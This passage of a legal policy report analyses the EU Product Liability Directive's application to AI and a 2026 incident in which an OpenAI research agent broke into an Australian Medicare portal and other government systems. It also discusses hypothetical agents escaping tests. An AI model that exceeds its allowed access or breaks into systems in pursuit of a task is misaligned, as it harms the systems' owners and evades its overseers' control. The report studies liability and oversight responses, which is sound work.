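- a defect, causation or both, if the claimant would find them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, and shows that they are likely.

The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions. The last one probably matters most for AI, because the recitals give machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and under them claimants should not have to explain how an AI system works. The presumption about safety rules could also let injured people use violations of the AI Act to support their claims. It fits the Act's requirements for high-risk systems better than its duties on general-purpose models, which mostly concern risks to society as a whole.

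### Defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service there. The Directive is therefore poorly suited to dealing with accidents in internal testing. If an unreleased model escaped from a test in California and deleted a Spanish family's photographs, its developer would have a strong defence.

The most disputed defence concerns development risks. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product was not enough to discover the defect. What its own staff knew does not matter. An AI developer could hardly use this defence for hallucinations, which are well known, but it might succeed with a completely new kind of failure. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists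 nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands. Finland's draft law leaves it out.

Complying with the law is a defence only if a legal requirement caused the defect. A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was careless, but a company cannot limit its liability to victims through its terms of use. Victims have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their claims generally expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

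### Which countries have adopted the rules

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must have in force by 9 December. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this work. Germany finished in October, according to Januschewsky. Eleven other countries had drafts in August, while France and Ireland had not published one and Spain had made no known progress. Austria had a draft by the autumn, but as of 4 December its government had not sent a bill to parliament.

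People cannot normally rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, they will have to use the old law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible.

The national laws also differ somewhat. Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is excessively difficult, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

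### An injured consumer

Suppose Lena, who lives in Hamburg, buys a new voice assistant from a Berlin company. The assistant uses an American developer's model through an API and can operate her kitchen appliances. She asks it to turn on the light, but it turns on the hob instead, a tea towel catches fire and she burns her hands.

| Possible defendant | What Lena must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
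| The Berlin company | The assistant was defective and caused her burns | Lena was careless to leave a towel on the hob |
| The American developer | The model was defective, made the assistant defective and so caused her burns | The Berlin company designed the assistant badly, for example without a confirmation step for the hob |
| The developer's importer or authorised representative in the EU | The same as against the developer | It is not an importer or representative in the Directive's sense |
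| The hob's manufacturer | The hob itself was defective and contributed to the fire | The hob worked normally |
| The shop | A defect caused her burns, and the shop failed to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of her request | It named the Berlin company |

Lena's easiest claim is against the Berlin company. Turning on a hob instead of a light is an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect. She would not have to find out whether the model or the company's own software caused the malfunction, because a manufacturer is also liable for the components in its product. She could claim her medical costs, lost wages, the damage to her kitchen and, under German law, money for pain and suffering, but not the price of the assistant.

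If the American developer is liable too, Lena can demand the full amount from either company. If the Berlin company pays, it could try to recover the money from the developer, although their contract may restrict this.

If the Berlin company is bankrupt, the claim against the developer becomes much more important. Lena could ask an American court to enforce a German judgment, but she may not need to, because an Irish subsidiary that sells the developer's models in Europe might count as the importer. The Directive also makes authorised representatives liable, and defines them as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. That definition seems to cover the representatives that the AI Act requires foreign model providers to appoint, though no court has decided this yet. If it does cover them, a small firm that agreed to handle a developer's paperwork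 could have to pay for injuries from a model it did not help build.

### A business that loses only money

Suppose a wholesale company in Lyon uses an AI purchasing agent that orders ten times too much fresh fish. Most of the fish spoils and the company loses €400,000. The company cannot claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can. Even if the owner ran the business in her own name, she could not recover the loss, because the Directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work.

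The wholesaler can sue the agent's seller for breach of contract, but the contract may limit the seller's liability. The wholesaler probably has no contract with the American developer whose model is inside the agent. To sue the developer, it would have to rely on French fault law and prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the loss.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in many cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

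The wholesaler would have gained only a little from this law, because it would still have had to prove carelessness and a purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. People who suffer discrimination lost more. A woman rejected by an employer's recruitment software because of her sex could have obtained evidence about the software and help in proving causation. She now depends on the ordinary rules of evidence and on discrimination law. The proposal would mainly have made claims easier to prove, without creating any new right to compensation.

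### How liability could change AI development

A company that expects to pay for injuries has a financial reason to prevent them. The yearly cost it expects is roughly:

expected liability = injuries × share of victims who win compensation × average payment

Suppose a defect in a company's product injures 40 people a year, each with losses of €50,000, and correcting it would cost €800,000. If a quarter of the victims win compensation, the company expects to pay €500,000 and would save money by leaving the defect alone. If easier proof raises the share to half, it expects to pay €1 million and should correct the defect. The calculation leaves out legal costs and reputational damage, both of which strengthen the case for correcting it.

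Under this pressure, a developer might test more for foreseeable misuse, delay risky features and watch for failures after release. It would also need good records. Germany's chambers of commerce (DIHK) complain in their *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that the disclosure rules force companies to prepare elaborate documentation. For a powerful AI model, better records of testing would be worth some of that effort. But Reed Smith points out that many member states do not protect the confidentiality of communications with in-house lawyers, so disclosure could discourage staff from writing down their concerns.

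Evidence from other products suggests that liability changes what companies do, but not always for the better. The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more research and development, except where the costs were very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after suppliers faced a wave of American lawsuits around 1990 and some large chemical companies stopped selling materials for implants.

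The implant case is a useful comparison because an AI model can also be a component of thousands of products. A developer worried about lawsuits might forbid customers to use its model in medicine, which would prevent some injuries but also block some good treatments. However, chemical companies earned very little from implants, while AI developers have more to lose by abandoning whole industries. American juries can also award much larger sums than most European courts, so the Directive will probably have a smaller effect.

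Liability can affect users as well. A 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for small American aircraft once the planes reached a certain age. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely after planes passed that age. A plausible explanation is that owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer.

### Very large harms and insurance

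Liability gives a company's owners too little reason to prevent disasters that would cost more than the company can pay. If a developer is worth €500 billion and its model causes €2 trillion of damage, the company can lose only a quarter of the total. A one-in-a-thousand chance of this disaster means an expected harm of €2 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only €500 million.

The Directive forbids member states to cap liability, which helps until the liable company goes bankrupt. The industry federation BDI considers the end of the caps unfair to manufacturers and fears abusive lawsuits, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister des Bundestages, 2026). Germany previously capped liability for injuries from the same defect at €85 million. A cap would make liability insurance easier to buy, but €85 million is a small sum for a leading AI developer.

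As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that US courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the company's conduct could easily have caused a catastrophe, so that the company pays before a catastrophe happens. Most European legal systems reject such punitive damages. The Directive lets member states set up compensation funds for victims whom nobody else can pay, but a fund makes companies more careful only if riskier companies contribute more. For the largest risks, safety requirements before release therefore matter more than compensation afterwards.

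Insurers could make liability more effective by charging careless developers higher premiums or requiring tests before they offer cover. But they need data on past losses to set premiums, and they have little for new AI systems. Some American insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Directive does not require manufacturers to have insurance, though the Commission must report on the availability of insurance when it evaluates the Directive. British law on self-driving cars offers a stronger model because the car's insurer must compensate the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer.

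### Untraceable harm and open-source models

The presumptions do not help a victim who cannot tell which product caused the harm. If criminals use an AI agent to hack a pensioner's computer, the police may never learn which model they used. Even if they do, the developer can argue that criminal misuse does not make its model defective. The Directive works much better when the harm comes from a household product labelled with the name of the company responsible for it.

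Some harms are traceable but too small to justify a lawsuit. The Directive allows another party, such as a consumer association, to sue on behalf of several victims, which makes these claims more realistic.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who publishes a small model as a hobby is therefore not liable under the Directive. But if a company builds the student's model into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects.

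The harder case is a large company that publishes its model's weights for free to attract customers to its other services. Januschewsky, a software developer, suspects that the company's commercial purpose will matter more than the fact that the weights are free. This seems right, since the Directive covers products supplied commercially even when they are free. Licences for some open-weight models also restrict their use, so these models may not meet the recitals' description of open-source software.

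### English law

English law still follows the approach of the EU's 1985 directive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective "goods", a term that probably excludes software that a customer only downloads or uses online. If Lena lived in Manchester and had bought the assistant as a smart speaker, she could argue that the speaker was defective. If the assistant were only an app, she would probably have to sue for negligence.

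To win a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. Manufacturers have owed this duty to consumers since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). The difficult part of a claim about an AI model is showing what a reasonable developer would have done differently. English courts already order defendants to disclose a good deal of evidence, so the main things claimants there lack are the Directive's presumptions and its clear rules on software and updates. English negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial losses, so it would not help the wholesaler much either.

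In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of product liability that covers AI and other new technologies. It can only recommend changes to the 1987 Act, which Parliament would have to pass. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the EU's Directive by the same deadline as the member states, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. Someone injured by an AI app in Belfast may therefore have a stronger claim than someone injured by the same app in London.

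## Harm across borders: the Medicare breach and international law

Product liability law does little to help a government when an AI agent enters its computers during a company's own research. This happened to Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The government had few ways to act against OpenAI under Australian law, and it has at best a weak claim against the United States under international law.

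### The breach and the delay

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a separate portal where researchers look up aggregate figures, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

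| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
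| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of its models' past behaviour, which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face and other platforms in July. It emailed its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information, deleted data or kept its access. The agent had read parts of some internal files and created a small test file.

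Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent had also accessed three other government systems, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led an official review. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticises OpenAI for disclosing the breach late and for the way it did so, but calls the company's later cooperation constructive. It also criticises the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks did not help officials recognise a new kind of incident.

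OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to members of parliament.

### Privacy and computer crime in Australian law

Australia's Privacy Act applies to foreign companies that do business in the country, so OpenAI's location would not have protected it. But the Act covers personal information, and the agent does not appear to have obtained any. The Act's rules on reporting data breaches would not have helped much either. If someone gains access to personal information an organisation holds and serious harm is likely, that organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected. OpenAI did not have to report that its agent had broken into someone else's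 system.

Computer crime law looks more promising at first. The federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, including through acts abroad that have a result in Australia. Prosecutors would need the attorney-general's consent to charge a foreign company for conduct entirely abroad, but the law's territorial reach is not the main difficulty.

The main difficulty is intent, because a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent cannot have intent or knowledge in law, because it is not a legal person. The prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI or one of its staff had that intent and knowledge. OpenAI says its models took "actions we did not intend".

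The Criminal Code offers one way around this, because a court can find that a company intended a crime if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the crime. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, objects to calling the agent's behaviour "misaligned" because developers build such models to overcome obstacles. A prosecutor could use McKay's point to argue that OpenAI tolerated break-ins. But the Code attributes to a company the acts of its employees, officers and agents, and "agent" here means a person or company acting for it, not software. It would also be hard to show that OpenAI tolerated break-ins before it knew about them, and careless supervision is not enough for this offence.

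Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called for a prosecution. By November, the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. A conviction would have embarrassed OpenAI but cost it little, since the maximum fine for a company was A$198,000 at the time of the breach.

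### The measures Australia has proposed

On 10 November the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations and announced a regulator for AI safety. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, describes the regulator as already established, but the government plans to introduce the necessary legislation only in 2027. AI companies would have to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
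- identify and reduce serious risks from their models;
- notify the government rapidly of cybersecurity incidents;
- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and follow a safety and security framework;
- adapt as standards and technology change.

The regulator could impose large penalties, and Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. These duties would cover development before release more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. They would also give Australian officials the access to models that British officials still have to request.

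A reporting duty would have shortened the delay but not removed it. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to tell Services Australia, and a strict deadline could have cut this to a few days. But OpenAI had first taken up to 54 days to notice the breach, and it could not have reported it before then. The duty to maintain security controls during development may therefore matter more, if it requires companies to monitor their agents while they run.

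The review also suggests protecting companies that report incidents and near misses. It refers to Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government may use information that a company shares about a cyberattack. Such protection would encourage companies to report early, but could also make it harder to punish them for what they report.

Another recommendation is to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent". A company would be guilty if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company is liable for its associates' bribes unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent them. The recommendation does not specify whether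 an AI company would also have to prove that it took reasonable steps. When journalists asked Albanese whether the Medicare breach would have violated the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

These laws would still depend on Australia's influence over companies based in California. The review recommends encouraging leading developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage". Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, believes the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the supply chain for frontier AI. This is too pessimistic, since developers also want Australian customers, but having staff and data centres in the country would make inspections and orders much easier to enforce. Arabia considers Australia's copyright licensing rules the main barrier to training models there, so the government may have to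 choose between protecting its authors and gaining influence over safety.

### State responsibility for a private company

Australia could also seek redress from the American government. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own acts, which include the conduct of its ministries, police and soldiers. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out when private conduct also counts as an act of the state. The main cases are when the state has given a company governmental powers, directs or controls what the company does, or later adopts the company's conduct as its own.

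The test of control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered abuses by the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States had armed, trained and paid. The Court held that the United States would be legally responsible for the abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed them, and that its support for the contras was not enough.

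OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI, and there is no evidence that an American official was involved. The American government's contracts with the company do not make the United States responsible for what the agent did. If the Pentagon had ordered OpenAI to search Australian government systems, the United States would be responsible for the search.

### How courts developed the duty of due diligence

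A state can be responsible for failing to control a private company even if it is not responsible for what the company did. This duty, called due diligence, requires the state to make reasonable efforts but not to succeed. Four decisions have shaped it.

The first involved a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, whose Canadian owner released sulphur dioxide that drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It awarded compensation and set detailed limits on how the smelter could operate. *Trail Smelter* therefore shows that international law can change how a private company runs its plant, in this case to the benefit of the United States.

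In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ ruled on a case in which two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than 40 people. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. A state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

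*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned factories that Uruguay had authorised on its river border with Argentina. The ICJ held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them and monitor private operators. It must also assess the environmental impact in advance if a project could cause significant harm across a border. Uruguay had broken a duty to inform Argentina, but Argentina could not prove that Uruguay had failed to prevent pollution.

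The ICJ applied the duty to greenhouse gases in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It said a state can be responsible if it fails to adopt the laws and measures needed to limit emissions from private companies. The duty is part of customary law, which binds states even if they have not joined the climate treaties. How much a state must do depends on its means, the available science, international standards and the seriousness of the risk. The ICJ considered the standard for climate change stringent.

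### Applying the duty to the United States

Knowledge is a weak point in Australia's case. OpenAI did not record the breach until August, and there is no sign that the American government knew of it in June. Australia could reply that a state must act on foreseeable risks, as in *Pulp Mills*, and that people had warned for years that agents might do such things. The review says that incidents of this kind "were warnings months ago". But *Corfu Channel* concerned a specific danger, a minefield that Albania must have known about, and general warnings about AI agents are much less specific.

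The strongest point is capacity, because the United States could hardly argue that it has no means of controlling a developer. A week before the Medicare breach, its export order had led Anthropic to switch off its newest models. Doubts about whether that order was legal under American law would not help the United States, because a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a violation of international law.

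It is harder to say which measures were reasonable. Australia could argue that the United States should at least have required developers to isolate risky tests, monitor their agents and warn foreign victims. Walsh points out that a developer can prevent such break-ins by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet, though this would rule out research tasks that need the web. The United States could reply that it already had laws against hacking and that no international standard required anything more specific.

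However, American law has gaps. The main federal law against hacking, like the Australian offence, requires intentional access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition of these incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach.

The harm was also small. The agent obtained some statistics and information about internal files, whereas *Trail Smelter* required serious consequences and *Pulp Mills* required significant damage. Australia spent time and money on repairs and an investigation, but this is unlikely to meet either standard. The prime minister described the effects as minor, which would make it harder for Australia to argue otherwise in court.

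*Corfu Channel* gives Australia an alternative argument, because the ICJ referred to other states' rights in that case and did not require a minimum level of damage. A foreign agent inside government computers arguably interferes with Australia's sovereignty even if it causes no damage. But governments disagree about whether a state violates sovereignty through unauthorised access alone, and the argument is even weaker when a private company gains access by accident.

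### Does the duty cover digital harm?

*Trail Smelter*, *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion all concern pollution. The International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm apply only to activities that risk harm through their physical consequences. An AI agent that damages a power station might meet this condition, but one that reads files in a database would not.

In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of international law experts applied existing law to cyber operations. The manual takes the broader view that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. But most of the experts thought this did not oblige a state to monitor its networks or take general preventive measures. The manual would therefore support a duty to stop a known attack more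 than a duty to regulate AI testing in advance.

The manual does not bind governments, and they disagree about due diligence in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that it applies, while Britain has said there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific rule. UN members have agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, but only as a voluntary norm. Australia's published position is that a state should take reasonable steps if it is aware of such an act and able to stop it. This would make it difficult for Australia to argue that the United States broke the law if the US government did not know about the breach.

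A later and worse incident would give Australia a much better case. Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test in 2027 and shuts down the booking systems of several Australian hospitals for a week, so patients miss urgent operations. After the incidents of 2026, the United States could no longer call the risk speculative, and the harm would clearly be serious. The two governments would still disagree about whether the duty covers AI testing and what it requires. But if the United States had done nothing by then, it would struggle to argue that it had made a reasonable effort.

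### Why Australia could hardly enforce a claim

The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent. Australia has accepted the Court's jurisdiction in general, with some exceptions, but the United States ended its general acceptance in 1986, after Nicaragua sued it. Australia could therefore bring a case against the United States only if a treaty sends this kind of dispute to the Court or the United States agrees to the particular case. Canada gave that kind of consent in *Trail Smelter*, but the American government has little reason to do the same over AI.

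A judgment is not always effective either. The ICJ ordered Albania to compensate Britain in 1949, and Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s. When Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to support its judgment against the United States, the United States used its veto.

The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and would not need American consent. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle whether due diligence covers digital harm. Lawyers could then cite it in national courts, and governments could use it in negotiations. The climate opinion came more than two years after the request, so an opinion on AI would probably come too late to affect models now in development.

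International law also lets an injured state take countermeasures, which means suspending some of its own obligations towards the state that broke the law to make that state comply. Australia might, for example, suspend a trade commitment to American software companies. It would first have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and its response would have to be proportionate to the injury. Countermeasures are risky when the original claim is doubtful, because if the United States had not broken the law, Australia's countermeasures would be illegal.

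Unfriendly but lawful measures, which lawyers call retorsion, are safer. Australia could stop buying OpenAI's products for government use without proving that anyone had broken international law. This would also affect the company directly, without relying on the US government to put pressure on it.

Politics makes a formal dispute even less likely. Australia depends on the United States for much of its defence and intelligence, including the nuclear-powered submarines it hopes to buy under the AUKUS agreement, and would probably not risk these over some health statistics. Albanese raised the breach in a speech to the United Nations, but he complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

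### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

States could avoid some of these uncertainties by agreeing on rules in a treaty. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Australia took part in the negotiations but was not among the first signatories.

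The convention requires its parties to make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. Governments must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, including documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. If AI has significantly affected people's rights, governments must give them enough information to challenge its use. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

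The exceptions weaken these duties considerably:

- **National security.** Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- **Private companies.** The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can choose between applying the convention's main duties and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks.
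- **Research and development.** The convention does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exception depends on whether a test could affect people's rights, so it suits accidents like the Medicare breach better than the AI Act's exclusion for testing does. An agent with internet access that looks for medical data could plausibly affect those rights, even if the agent in this breach found no personal records. But a government that has chosen "other appropriate measures" for private companies could still respond with little more than voluntary guidance.

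The convention also has no court, inspectors or fines. Its parties report to a conference of member governments, which can discuss problems and make recommendations. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and none did so in the first year. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified it, so the convention does not bind the country where most leading developers are. Ratification would change little for the EU because the AI Act already contains stricter rules.

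### The UN panel and Canada's proposed board

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individual experts and publish a yearly summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The panel cannot make a company hand over documents or a government change its laws, and its reports are not allowed to prescribe policy. In February 2026 the United States nevertheless voted against appointing the panel's members.

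The panel could still strengthen future claims about due diligence. In its climate opinion, the ICJ relied on the UN climate panel's reports as the best available science on the causes and risks of climate change. If the AI panel describes how agents escape from tests and how developers can prevent escapes, a government will find it harder to say that it did not know of the risk or had no reasonable way to reduce it.

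Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Uuk reports that the open letter calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also asks EU leaders to support this board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board before he became Canada's prime minister. It monitors risks, coordinates standards and reviews whether its members follow them, but its charter creates no legal obligations. Banks follow international financial standards because national regulators turn them into binding rules.

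If Canada's board worked the same way, it could help governments agree on how to isolate test agents or how quickly to report a break-in, but it could not compel OpenAI to do anything. Regulators in Australia or the EU could then enforce the agreed rules, and American developers would have to comply when selling there. The board could inspect laboratories or stop a training run in the United States only if a treaty that the United States had joined gave it those powers.

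The EU is also trying again to negotiate a global agreement. It hopes the Democrats' victory in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 has improved the chances, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time. Congress cannot conclude a treaty by itself, because the president negotiates treaties and two-thirds of the Senate must approve them. A federal law requiring developers to notify foreign victims of break-ins would be easier to achieve, though President Trump could veto it.
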